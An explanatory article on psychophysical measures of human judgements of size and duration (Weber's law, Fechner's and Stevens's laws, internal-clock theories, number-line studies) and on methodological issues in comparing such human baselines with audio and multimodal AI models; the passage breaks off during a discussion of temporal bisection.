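# Human judgement of magnitude and duration as a baseline for comparing people and AI models

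## How judgements of size and duration are measured

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements of a stimulus relate to its physical value. Experimenters present a stimulus whose length, loudness, number or duration they know, such as a line, a tone, a set of dots or a stretch of time, and compare people's answers with the true value. Gustav Fechner named the field in 1860 and developed many of its methods, building on Ernst Heinrich Weber's experiments with lifted weights. People misjudge quantities in fairly regular ways. In the past few years, researchers have begun to give similar tests to AI models and compare the results with those from people.

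Suppose an experimenter plays two tones, lasting 2.0 and 2.4 seconds, to a person and to a model that accepts audio. Both identify the second tone as longer. When asked how long the first tone lasted, the person gives 1.8 seconds and the model gives 2.0. This one pair of answers cannot show which is the better judge of time, because the person might give 2.1 on the next trial and the model might give 2.0 for every tone. A fair comparison needs enough repeated answers to separate consistent error from random variation, a procedure that uses the same question for both, and some idea of what the person's answers measure.

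*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 audio systems on two kinds of question about duration. One presented two clips, separated by half a second of silence, and asked which was longer. The other presented a single clip and asked whether it was longer than 2.4 seconds, without requiring an estimate in seconds. People scored 100% on the comparison and 83% on the cut-off. Qwen3-Omni, the best system overall, scored 73% and 80%, while GPT-4o-Audio scored close to chance, at 44% and 54%. The human scores come from only three listeners, who answered ten questions of each kind and heard every clip three times, whereas each model answered a hundred. Percentage correct also doesn't show whether errors came from a consistent bias in one direction or from random scatter, which psychophysics measures separately.

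### The basic measures

An imaginary listener hears a 2.0-second tone five times, mixed in with other tones, and estimates it at 1.6, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0 seconds. The mean estimate is 1.8 seconds. Bias is the average judgement minus the true value, so here it is −0.2 seconds. Some researchers prefer a ratio. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* divides the estimate by the true duration, so a ratio under 1 is an underestimate. This listener's ratio is 0.90.

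Noise is the spread of judgements when the same stimulus is repeated. The five estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds and a mean of 1.8 seconds. Dividing the first by the second gives the coefficient of variation (CV), 0.2 / 1.8 = 0.11. Because the CV has no unit, researchers can use it to compare noise for a 2-second tone with noise for a 20-second tone. Timing researchers use the term scalar variability when noise grows in proportion to duration, so that the CV stays constant.

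A model can have either bias or noise without the other. A model that answered 1.8 five times in a row would have the same bias as the listener and no noise. A model that answered 1.0, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.0 would have no bias, but its CV of 0.5 would make any single answer unreliable.

The listener compares the standard, a 2.0-second tone, with tones of five different durations, a hundred times each, and says each time which tone was longer.

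| Comparison tone (seconds) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Longer than the standard", out of 100 | 9 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 91 |

A smooth curve through these points is a psychometric function: it relates the proportion of a given response to the stimulus value. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* writes it in a common form,

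ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x),

where x is the stimulus value and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, often the cumulative normal distribution. The guess rate γ is the floor of the curve. It is 0 for the data above, but 0.5 if the experimenter plots the proportion of correct choices, since a guesser is right half the time. The lapse rate λ allows for errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as a finger on the wrong key. With λ at 0, a cumulative normal with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.30 fits the invented listener almost exactly.

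Two values summarise most of the curve. The point of subjective equality is the duration at which the listener says "longer" half the time, here 2.0 seconds. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that the listener detects at a stated rate, often 75%. For this listener it is 0.2 seconds, the distance between the 50% and 75% points. *Beware bisection* (Öztel, Stanfield-Wiswell and Wiener, 2026) uses half the distance between the 25% and 75% points, under the older name of difference limen, which is also 0.2 seconds here. The Weber fraction is the JND divided by the size of the stimulus, 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.10, or 10%. Sun and colleagues put the human figure at roughly 10–15% for sounds lasting from some hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, so the invented listener is at the more precise end of that range.

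The same listener underestimated the tone by a tenth when answering in seconds, yet the point of subjective equality shows no bias. If every tone seems a tenth too short, the standard and the comparison both seem shorter by the same proportion, so the choice between them is unaffected. Choices are therefore informative about noise but rather poor at revealing a bias that both stimuli share. The CV of 0.11 and the Weber fraction of 0.10 happen to be close, but converting one into the other requires assumptions about how much noise each tone contributes.

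Weber's law states that the JND is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

ΔI = k · I,

with I the size of the stimulus, ΔI the JND and k the Weber fraction. If k is 0.10, the listener needs a difference of 0.2 seconds at 2 seconds, 0.4 at 4 seconds, and only 0.06 at 0.6 seconds. Öztel and Balcı (2025), in *Psychophysical dissection of temporal error monitoring*, put it in words: what makes two stimuli distinguishable is their ratio and not their absolute difference. The law is an approximation, and it fails near the limits of what people can sense. It also concerns only the differences people can detect; Fechner's logarithmic law and Stevens's power law go further and describe how strong a stimulus seems.

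A test can deliberately use differences much larger than the JND. The durations in *SonicBench* differ by 30–50%, and the hypothetical listener would detect a 30% difference about 98 times in 100. Scores on such a test show whether a model can do the task at all, but they don't provide a Weber fraction.

### The tasks

García-Pérez (2014), in *Does time ever fly or slow down?*, sorts timing tasks by the type of answer people give. Tasks that ask for a quantity produce a psychophysical function, which maps true duration onto reported duration. When people instead give a choice or a category, the results form a psychometric function, like the one above.

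In forced choice, respondents must pick one of a fixed set of answers, such as which of two tones is longer. They cannot answer "don't know", so the data include guesses. The standard, which is the stimulus that others are compared with, may stay the same throughout the session or change from trial to trial.

In category rating, people choose one of a few ordered labels. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* had people rate how quickly time had passed on a five-step scale from "very slow" to "very fast". Each respondent decides where one label ends and the next begins, so two people who felt the same thing may well label it differently.

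Magnitude estimation, in the strict sense, means assigning numbers in proportion to how strong stimuli seem. For example, a person who gives one tone a 10 gives the next a 20 if it seems twice as loud. Later writers use the term for any task that asks for a quantity. Strict magnitude estimates can't be scored by their error in decibels or seconds, because respondents choose their own scale and its numbers have no unit.

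Judgements of duration can be measured in three further ways. In verbal estimation, the person reports a duration in clock units. *Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting* showed people a circle for 3, 7, 14, 30 or 64 seconds, three times each in random order, and had them type its duration as a whole number of seconds. In production, the same people were given a number of seconds and pressed a key to start and end an interval of that length. Estimation always came first because the production task would have revealed the five durations. Reproduction uses no numbers. In the experiments that Öztel and Balcı reanalysed, a blue square stayed on the screen for a few seconds, and the participant then marked out the same duration with two key presses.

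The same distortion can affect the three tasks differently. The invented listener, to whom 2.0 seconds seems like 1.8, gives too low an estimate. Asked to produce 2 seconds, this listener would wait until the interval felt that long, which takes about 2.2 seconds, and so would overshoot. Reproduction would be about right, because the distortion applies to both the original and the copy. Real people's judgements fit this arithmetic less neatly. García-Pérez notes that the psychophysical function changes with the method, the instructions and even the device that collects the responses.

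Bisection is a category task for durations. The experimenter plays a short and a long example, the anchors, until the person knows them. The person then hears durations in between and judges which anchor each is closer to. Plotting how often each duration is judged closer to the long anchor gives a curve. Its 50% point, called the bisection point, measures bias, and its steepness measures precision. Öztel and colleagues also describe a "partition" version without anchors, in which people classify each duration as short or long compared with those they have heard so far.

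### Knowing that the question will come

Judgements of duration, unlike those of lines or dots, depend on whether the person knows in advance that they will be asked. In prospective timing, the person knows and can attend to the time passing. *Mapping the neural basis of the perception of "flow of time"* gives the example of waiting three minutes for instant noodles. In retrospective timing, the person is asked unexpectedly afterwards, as when someone tries to work out how long the morning's meeting lasted. The review links prospective timing mainly to attention and retrospective timing mainly to memory.

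Prospective and retrospective timing also produce different estimates. *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*, a study of video-game players, cites a meta-analysis in which prospective estimates were 16% higher than retrospective ones, and reports a 23% gap among its own players. Both gaps are larger than the invented listener's whole bias, so a human baseline is of little use unless we know which kind of timing produced it.

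A question about duration can surprise a participant only once, so *Temporal Aspects of Memory* took a single retrospective estimate from each person. One answer per person is enough to estimate a group's average bias, but it cannot separate noise within a person from differences between people. In *Judgment of duration and passage of time in prospective and retrospective conditions*, some participants who did not expect the question had been thinking about time anyway, though less than those who expected it. An experimenter can repeat the surprise question any number of times with a model that starts each trial with an empty context.

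### How a model receives a stimulus and returns an answer

Before a model can process a stimulus, software turns it into tokens, the units that the model takes in as a sequence. Text is the simplest case. A sentence giving a tone's length as 2.0 seconds becomes a few tokens that state the duration explicitly. A model can still judge the duration poorly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tested a Llama and a Mistral model on magnitudes given as text and found that both performed at chance when discriminating durations.

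An image encoder divides a picture into patches and represents them as tokens. An audio encoder similarly divides sound into stretches of time. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that reads text, audio and video in a single sequence, with one audio token for each short window of fixed length. The open model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses 40 audio tokens per second, so the 2.0-second tone becomes 80 tokens and the 2.4-second tone becomes 96, arranged in a single sequence, as text is.

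People in laboratory experiments get instructions and practice, while a model gets a prompt, where the closest equivalent to practice is an in-context example, a worked case placed before the question. *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) adapted a human experiment in which listeners name familiar tunes played at different speeds. The human listeners qualified by recognising six of eight tunes unaided at normal speed. None of the 21 models reached that standard, even with the titles listed as options. When the prompt also included labelled recordings of the tunes, seven models qualified in at least one version of the test, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. In the main experiment, each tune looped until the human listener answered, but played only twice for the models.

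Sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, and higher settings make it choose less probable tokens more often. Temperature strongly affects the psychometric function. Suppose a model's probabilities match the invented listener's table, with "longer" at 25% for the 1.8-second tone and 75% for the 2.2-second tone. At a temperature of 1, its answers reproduce the table. At 0, it never answers "longer" to the 1.8-second tone and always does to the 2.2-second tone. The curve becomes a step and the JND falls almost to zero, although the model has extracted the same information from the sound.

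Abbood and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could. The exceptions were Qwen3 Omni Thinking, which they ran at 0.6 because its output at 0 was very poor, and MiMo-V2.5, which has no temperature control. Some of the newest models don't let users choose the temperature. The AI company Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the setting, and according to its *Release notes* (2026), including it can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

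An experimenter can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method for multiple-choice questions, which is to compute the log probability of each possible answer given the question and take the highest as the model's answer. An experimenter who keeps all the probabilities, not only the highest, recovers the 25% and the 75%. But many providers do not release them. *MORABLES* (2025) lists open models as suitable for this method and GPT-4o as partly suitable, through the probabilities of its 20 most likely tokens. It does not list Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or reasoning models such as o3-mini as suitable.

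The probabilities may also differ from the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, and found that the most likely first token often didn't match the written answer. For instance, a reply may open with "Sure" or turn into a refusal. Forcing the reply to begin with an option letter did not remove the mismatch. Written replies are also difficult to score because the answer has to be found in the text. Sun and colleagues searched each reply for an A or a B and marked it wrong if it contained neither. Under this scoring, a system called BAT averaged 3% on questions where guessing would average 50%.

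### Four views of what a human result measures

Suppose all of this has gone well, and a model matches the invented listener with a mean estimate of 1.8 seconds for the 2.0-second tone and a CV of 0.11. The significance of the match depends on what produces the human figures, and psychologists disagree about that. Some think the answers reflect a sensory scale. On this view, the tone seemed to last 1.8 seconds, and researchers can use enough such estimates to recover the rule relating physical magnitude to felt magnitude. Others attribute timing errors to an internal clock, whose speed produces the bias and whose irregularity produces the noise. A third view is that the listener learns the range of durations in the session and shifts estimates toward its middle, so the 1.8-second estimate is partly due to the shorter tones that came before.

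The remaining view is that much of the result comes from the procedure, meaning the instructions, the answer options and the order of trials. Öztel and colleagues found evidence for this by accident while timing people's judgements of dot displays. Displays with more dots seemed to last longer when people compared them with reference durations they had learned in training, but shorter when people sorted the durations without any references.

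## The view that number responses reveal a sensory scale

A listener might call one tone 10 and another, four times as intense, 16. Psychologists who hold the sensory-scale view take these numbers almost literally and conclude that the second tone sounded about 1.6 times as loud. Nobody can observe how loud a tone sounds to someone else, so psychologists have to infer the rule relating loudness to intensity from behaviour. Fechner derived it from the smallest differences people can detect. A century later, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people for numbers instead. He accepted much the same facts as Fechner about which differences people can detect, but arrived at a different law.

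### Fechner's logarithm

If the Weber fraction is 10%, the next value above 100 units that a person can tell apart from it is 110, followed by 121, 133, 146, 161, 177 and 195, each 10% above the one before. The distance from 100 to 200 is ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3 steps. The distance from 200 to 400 is also about 7.3 steps, although the physical distance is twice as large.

So far this is only a fact about discrimination. Fechner turned it into a fact about sensation by assuming that every JND feels equally large. Equal ratios of the stimulus then add equal amounts of sensation, which is how a logarithm behaves. In symbols, if a change of kI adds one unit to the sensation S, then sensation grows at the rate

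dS/dI = 1/(kI),

and summing from the threshold I₀, the weakest stimulus that a person can detect, gives Fechner's law:

S = (1/k) ln(I/I₀).

For a doubling, this formula gives 6.9 units instead of 7.3, because the calculus treats the steps as infinitely small.

Fechner made the same point in *Elements of Psychophysics* with a table of logarithms. Going from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100 raises the base-10 logarithm by the same 0.0414. His formula gives negative values to stimuli below the threshold, and he took these to stand for unconscious sensations. In a late paper, *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he defended the underlying principle that magnitudes people judge equal can be added, so that n of them make a magnitude n times as large. The JND would then be a unit of sensation, as the centimetre is a unit of length.

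Discrimination in animals fits Weber's law approximately on average, according to the meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, but individual results often depart from it in either direction. Fechner allowed for such departures. He held that where Weber's law fails, experimenters can still measure the JNDs and add them up, though the sum will not follow a logarithmic curve. Later theorists agree that the logarithm is dispensable. According to *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016), it has no special status in the general theory that Dzhafarov and Colonius built from local discriminability. Fechner's approach does require the JNDs to be equal, and Stevens attacked that assumption.

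### Stevens's power law

*Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes two forms of magnitude estimation. In one, the experimenter presents a reference stimulus and assigns it a number, called the modulus, such as 10, and respondents scale all later numbers to it. In the other, there is no modulus, and respondents choose their own scale. Stevens recommended taking medians because an occasional respondent may give numbers arbitrarily far from everyone else's.

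He insisted that psychophysicists ask how loud a tone seems. A respondent who tries to work out its level in decibels is doing a different job, more like a wool grader's. By this standard, the invented listener's answer of 1.8 seconds is an estimate of a physical value. It may depend on what the listener knows about seconds as well as on how long the tone felt.

When Stevens plotted the numbers against the stimuli, they followed a power law,

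S = c · Iᵃ,

where a is the exponent and c depends on the numbers the respondent happens to use. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log S = log c + a log I, the equation of a straight line whose slope is a. Suppose a person looks at lights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units and calls them 10, 12.6, 15.9 and 20. On logarithmic axes the points lie on a line. Its slope is log(20/10) / log(8/1) = 0.301 / 0.903, or 0.33. Someone who called the first light 50 and the last 100 would produce a higher line with the same slope, so the choice of modulus doesn't affect the exponent. Fechner's law would give a bend on these axes.

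When the stimulus doubles, the reported number is multiplied by 2ᵃ, where a is the exponent. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents* lists values of a for most of the sensations below. The exponent for duration comes from experiments with white noise.

| Sensation | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the report by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small patch in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 |
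| Area of a square | 0.7 | 1.62 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Duration | 1.1 | 2.14 |
| Heaviness of lifted weights | 1.45 | 2.73 |
| Electric shock to the fingers | 3.5 | 11.31 |

An exponent below 1 means compression. Line length is almost uncompressed and duration is slightly expanded, so a 4-second tone should seem a little more than twice as long as a 2-second tone to the invented listener.

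Exponents also depend on the physical unit. Stevens gives about 0.3 for loudness as a function of sound intensity, while Appalachian State University gives 0.67 as a function of sound pressure. Because intensity grows with the square of pressure, the two exponents describe practically the same curve. Comparing a person's exponent with a model's therefore requires first checking which physical unit each one uses.

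### Matching one sense to another

By 1958, Stevens had reported that the power law seemed to hold on at least 16 perceptual continua, the dimensions along which sensations vary. But all those results depended on people using numbers in proportion to what they felt, which they may not do. In cross-modality matching, a person instead adjusts a stimulus in one sense to match a stimulus in another, without using numbers.

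In an experiment by J. C. Stevens, the observer saw two lights and adjusted two sounds until the ratio of their loudnesses seemed to equal the ratio of the brightnesses. The physical ratios came out about the same, as they should if brightness and loudness are both power functions with similar exponents. Matches can also be predicted when the exponents differ. For example, if the exponent is 1.0 for length and 0.33 for brightness, a light would have to become about eight times as intense to match a doubling in the length of a line.

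Matching has two weaknesses as a check. First, as Stevens acknowledged, it gives only the relative size of the exponents. If lights and sounds match at equal physical ratios, both exponents could be 0.3, or both could be 0.6.

The other is more serious, because a person whose sensations followed Fechner's law could produce the same matches. Suppose this person equates differences in sensation instead of ratios. The difference between two brightnesses is then a constant times ln(B₁/B₂), and the difference between two loudnesses is another constant times ln(L₁/L₂). Setting them equal makes one physical ratio a power of the other, as Stevens's theory predicts. His argument therefore works only if people judge ratios when asked to, and he himself cited an experiment by Garner in which observers seemed unable to separate equating ratios from equating differences. Matching does show that the regularity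 isn't a by-product of people's habits with numbers, but it doesn't settle whether Stevens's law or Fechner's produces it.

### "How much" and "what kind"

In *On the psychophysical law*, Stevens (1957) divided perceptual continua into two classes and proposed the power law only for the first, which he called prothetic. Prothetic continua concern how much of something there is, and include loudness, brightness, heaviness, length, area, numerousness and duration. Metathetic continua concern what kind of thing it is or where it is, and include pitch and visual position. Stevens suspected that this distinction had a physiological basis. A louder tone adds excitation to what is already there, whereas a higher tone moves the excitation to another place. But he admitted that too little was known about the physiology, and he preferred to classify continua by the patterns in people's judgements.

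The main test is whether just noticeable differences (JNDs) are equal in subjective size. For pitch they roughly are, so Fechner's method works there. On prothetic continua, according to Stevens, a JND feels larger the further up the scale it lies. Similarly, when people sort loudnesses into supposedly equal categories, the categories are narrow at the quiet end, where small differences are easy to hear, and wide at the loud end. Plotted against magnitude estimates, category ratings form a curve that flattens toward the top.

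Two other signs of a prothetic continuum are errors of order. The second of two equal stimuli tends to seem greater than the first. When people divided a 40-decibel range into four equal-seeming steps of loudness, they set the middle level 5 to 8 decibels higher if they heard the tones in ascending order. Length, number and duration all belong to this "how much" class, so a human baseline for any of them can shift with the order of the stimuli even when nobody is asked for a number.

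### Two laws from the same Weber fractions

If the Weber fraction is 10%, 7.3 JNDs separate 100 units from 200 in both Fechner's and Stevens's accounts. For Fechner, any doubling adds 7.3 units of sensation. For Stevens, with the exponent for brightness, a doubling multiplies the sensation by 1.26, and each JND makes it 3.2% stronger. A JND therefore adds 0.32 to a sensation of 10 and 3.2 to a sensation of 100. Discrimination data can't distinguish these accounts, because they give only the number of JNDs, not how large each one feels.

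Stevens thought he had independent evidence that just noticeable differences (JNDs) vary in size. He measured loudness in sones, a unit based on judgements of ratio and magnitude, and noted that people would confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1.0 and 1.5 sones. The louder pair is twice as far apart in sones but harder to tell apart. If sones measure loudness, JNDs are unequal. A follower of Fechner will reply that the example shows only that sones do not measure loudness.

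Exponents from magnitude estimation are typically about twice as large as exponents from category ratings of the same stimuli. In *Reconciling Fechner and Stevens*, Krueger (1989) attributed the excess to the expansive way people use numbers. Once corrected for this, magnitude estimates generally agree with category ratings and with summed JNDs. Krueger therefore kept Stevens's power function but with lower exponents. Krueger also accepted Fechner's view that JNDs are equal, at least within one sense under one set of conditions, but rejected his reliance on Weber's law. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* takes a similar approach to hearing, keeping Fechner's use of JNDs and replacing Weber's law with a more general formula.

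A more recent proposal leaves both sets of data as they are. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, suppose that each stimulus produces an internal response that varies from one occasion to the next. Ratings reflect the average response, and discrimination reflects how fast the average changes compared with the noise around it. Let the average be Iᵃ and the standard deviation g·Iᵃ, a fixed share g of the average. A change ΔI shifts the average by about a·Iᵃ⁻¹·ΔI. If people notice a shift of one standard deviation, then

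ΔI / I = g / a.

The right-hand side of the equation doesn't contain I, so Weber's law holds for any exponent. An exponent of 1.0 with 10% noise gives a Weber fraction of 10%, and so does an exponent of 0.33 with 3.3% noise. Fechner's logarithm with constant noise also gives Weber's law. Fechner inferred the shape of the scale from JNDs alone, which is possible only if one already knows how the noise varies.

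Zhou and colleagues then tested the idea on published data for sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of two kinds of sound. They fitted a curve to the discrimination thresholds for each, added a model of noise based on the firing of neurons, and derived the expected ratings. The derived curves matched the average ratings well in all five cases. But they chose three adjustable values in each curve to fit the ratings, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The simple version of the theory also implies that the ratings should have a constant coefficient of variation. Green and Luce had found roughly this for the loudness of a 1,000 Hz tone.

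Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026), in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, accept this theory's account of discrimination but reject its account of ratings. A compressed sensation reported on an evenly spaced mental scale of numbers produces the same ratings as an expanded sensation reported on a compressed one. They recommend instead showing a person three stimuli and asking which of two pairs is further apart. In simulations of 1,200 such trials, their method recovered the true scale when it was compressed or straight, even where different combinations of scale and noise produced identical Weber fractions. It did not reliably recover steeply expanding scales when there was a lot of noise. The simulated observers were also built to follow the method's decision rule, which real observers may not do. The method still seems the most promising way to separate the sensory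 scale from the use of numbers, and it requires only a choice between two pairs.

### How many dots?

Adults shown up to about four dots report the number quickly and almost without error. When there are more dots and no time to count, they estimate, and their estimates vary more as the number grows. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* links these estimates to a "number sense", an imprecise representation of quantity that people share with some animals, and to neurons in humans and monkeys that respond selectively to particular numbers.

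Many researchers have given this number sense a logarithmic scale, applying Fechner's law to number. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* sets out the usual model, in which a display of x dots produces an internal value that varies around ln(x) with constant noise. In the paper's experiment, people saw two circles for 0.7 seconds, one with 50 dots and one with 54. The model places these numbers 0.077 apart, the same distance as 100 and 108, so it predicts that the two pairs are equally hard to tell apart. An evenly spaced scale whose noise grows in proportion to number predicts this too, so discrimination data again can't show which scale is correct.

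Supporters of the logarithmic scale have therefore relied on another task, the number line. The participant sees a line with one dot at the left end and, say, 30 at the right, and points to where a cloud of dots belongs. Young children and adults without formal schooling typically spread small numbers out and crowd large ones together, as a logarithmic scale would. Stevens had used a similar task for loudness and lifted weights, in which people spaced sliders along a bar. He found the same kind of distortion as in his category scales and attributed it to the unequal JNDs of prothetic continua.

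In *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation based on central tendency bias, the pull of judgements toward the middle of the range. The pull is stronger when a judgement is less certain, and large numbers are harder to judge than small ones. In their illustrative example, 6 dots are placed at about 8 on the line and 24 at about 19. The upper end shifts more than the lower, so the responses form a curve that looks logarithmic.

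In one experiment, 78 students each placed nine clouds of 4 to 28 dots on a line that ended at 30 dots. The researchers fitted the answers with a mixture of a straight line and a logarithm to measure how much they bent away from a straight line. Purely logarithmic answers would put 10 dots at about 20. The logarithmic share of the mixture fell from about 0.7 on the first trial to about 0.2 by the ninth, in under two minutes. A fixed sensory scale shouldn't straighten out that quickly. The answers also became less scattered over the same trials, and the trials with the most scatter had the strongest bend. The correlation between scatter and bend was 0.85, and it was 0.92 in an earlier data set from Kim and Opfer.

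Kim and Opfer had interpreted their results the opposite way, because the bend was strongest on the first trial, when no earlier trials could have influenced the judgement. Cicchini and colleagues reply that the line is on the screen from the start, and a person who is unsure can shift their placement toward its centre. With a single adjustable value for all nine trials, their model accounted for 91% of the variation in the students' average placements and 80% in Kim and Opfer's data. The logarithmic mixtures accounted for 94% and 90%, but with 18 adjustable values.

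A second experiment, which used colour instead of number, provides stronger evidence. Ninety new participants placed coloured patches on a line running from peach to yellow-green. For half of them, the patches became more speckled with random colour toward the green end, to imitate the greater uncertainty of large numbers. Their first placements followed an almost exactly logarithmic curve. For the other half, the speckle increased toward the peach end, and the curve bent the opposite way. Nobody supposes that the brain encodes hue logarithmically and reverses the code when the speckle moves, so uneven uncertainty was enough to produce the curves.

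Kim and Opfer's data on written numerals also fit this explanation. Adults who placed numerals instead of dots showed no bend on the first trial, and their answers scattered much less.

These results mean that the number line is no longer evidence for a logarithmic number sense, but they don't rule one out. A logarithmic code with constant noise would make large numbers harder to judge in absolute terms, and Cicchini and colleagues' explanation requires only that extra uncertainty, whatever its source. The same students produced the bend on the first trial and the nearly straight line eight trials later, so a curve fitted to either one alone would have given a misleading picture of how they perceive number.

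## The view that timing errors reveal an internal clock

Stevens's exponent for duration is about 1.1, so felt time should grow almost in proportion to real time. But this does not explain why the invented listener's five estimates of the same 2.0-second tone ranged from 1.6 to 2.0 seconds. Psychologists who believe in an internal clock start from this variation and suppose that people and other animals have a mechanism rather like a stopwatch.

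The best-known version, scalar expectancy theory, came out of animal research. Gibbon (1977), in *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing*, drew on an experiment in which pigeons could earn food only after a fixed wait of between 30 seconds and 50 minutes. The birds responded little at first and more as the time approached. The curves for short and long waits lay on top of one another when response rate was plotted against the fraction of the wait that had passed. A bird that reached half its top rate 20 seconds into a 30-second wait would reach it about 33 minutes into a 50-minute one. Gibbon called this property scalar timing, meaning that average judgements follow the real duration and their CV stays constant.

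### From pulses to an answer

Gibbon, Church and Meck gave the theory its standard form in 1984. Wearden (2004), in *Decision processes in models of timing*, describes three levels: a clock, a pair of memories and a decision. Suppose the listener hears the 2.0-second tone and has a pacemaker that emits about 50 pulses a second. When the tone begins, a switch closes and lets the pulses through to an accumulator, which counts them. When the tone ends, the switch opens, leaving about 100 pulses in the accumulator. Working memory holds this total for the rest of the trial. Reference memory holds durations that matter for longer, such as a standard learned at the start of the session. A decision process then compares a value drawn from reference memory with the total in working memory and produces an answer.

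The answers therefore reflect the clock only indirectly. Two people with identical clocks may give different answers because one remembers the standard less well or demands a closer match before calling two tones equal.

### Why a pulse counter is not enough

The simplest pacemaker emits pulses at random, each independent of the last, at a constant average rate. This is a Poisson process. At λ pulses a second, an interval of t seconds contains λt pulses on average, with a standard deviation of √(λt), so

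CV = √(λt) / (λt) = 1 / √(λt).

A clock that counted randomly timed pulses would be proportionally more precise for longer intervals, because long and short gaps between pulses partly cancel out, and they cancel more fully when there are more of them. At an average of 50 pulses a second, the coefficient of variation would be 0.14 for a 1-second interval and 0.07 for a 4-second interval.

People don't show this improvement when they time without counting. Wearden (1991), in *Do Humans Possess an Internal Clock with Scalar Timing Properties?*, reanalysed an experiment in which three people produced intervals of 0.5 to 32 seconds. Their combined CV stayed between 0.14 and 0.16. Over the same range, the CV of a random counter at 50 pulses a second would fall from 0.20 to 0.025.

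The theory therefore needs another source of noise, one that grows with the duration itself. The classic version puts much of it in reference memory. An animal that repeatedly waits 30 seconds for food might store one wait as 28 seconds and another as 34. If memory distorts durations by a percentage, the typical error doubles when the duration doubles. Let m be the CV of the remembered standard. If memory and pacemaker vary independently, then

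CV² = m² + 1 / (λt).

With m at 0.12 and 50 pulses a second, the CV still falls, from 0.19 at 1 second to 0.14 at 4 seconds. With 5,000 pulses a second, it is 0.12 at both durations. To keep the CV roughly constant, the pacemaker has to be so fast or regular that its own noise hardly matters, so most of the noise in this theory comes from outside the clock.

There is some evidence for noise in memory. According to *The Disruption of Memory Consolidation of Duration Introduces Noise*, interfering with people's memory of a newly learned duration makes the remembered duration noisier and longer. But Wearden and Lejeune (2007), in *Scalar properties in human timing*, review an experiment that used new durations on every trial, so people couldn't build up a standard in memory. The noise was still scalar (it grew in proportion to duration, giving a constant CV), except at very short durations.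 Wearden also tried three arrangements of the noise in his computer model, and all three fitted the data about equally well, so a constant CV doesn't show where the noise arises.

### Comparison by ratio

Gibbon proposed that animals compare durations by their ratio. In his account, a pigeon's expectation of food is the value of the reward, H, divided by the time left to wait. If the bird expects a wait of x seconds, its expectation is H/x at the start and H/(x − t) after t seconds. It begins to respond rapidly when expectation has grown by some factor b:

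[H/(x − t)] / [H/x] = x/(x − t) > b.

If b is 3, the bird speeds up two-thirds of the way through the wait. Animals do roughly this whether the wait is 30 seconds or 30 minutes. H cancels out, so a more tempting reward should not make the bird speed up sooner.

Wearden applied a similar rule to people who had learned a 400-millisecond standard and had to say whether other tones matched it. They say yes if the difference between the standard s and the new tone t is small relative to the new tone:

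|s − t| / t < b.

The difference between a 300-millisecond tone and the 400-millisecond standard, divided by the tone's own duration, is 1/3. For a 500-millisecond tone it is 1/5. With a threshold of 0.25, the model would accept the longer tone as the standard and reject the shorter one, and people do mistake the longer tone for the standard more often. Rats make both errors equally often, so the model for rats divides by the standard's duration instead. Wearden admits choosing the divisor to fit the data. The threshold has better support from an experiment he ran with a colleague. When they gave more points for correctly recognising the standard, the fitted threshold rose, and when they gave more for correctly rejecting other tones, it fell.

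The ratio rule also predicts where people should place the midpoint in bisection. With anchors of 3 and 12 seconds, the duration T that is equally similar to both satisfies

T / 3 = 12 / T,

so T² = 36 and T is 6 seconds. It is twice the short anchor and half the long one. This is the geometric mean. A person who compared differences instead would choose the arithmetic mean, 7.5 seconds. However, a clock with a logarithmic scale also gives 6 seconds if the person compares differences on that scale. Bisection therefore leaves the same ambiguity between scale and comparison that divided Fechner and Stevens.

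Animals usually bisect near the geometric mean, but people often come closer to the arithmetic mean. Wearden found a bisection point of 0.44 seconds both with anchors of 0.2 and 0.8 seconds and with anchors of 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, although the geometric mean fell from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds. Sanderson (2024), in *A bias-free test of human temporal bisection*, suspected that the choice of test durations was responsible. Half of the test durations lie above the arithmetic mean if they are evenly spaced between the anchors, and people tend to divide their answers equally between "short" and "long".

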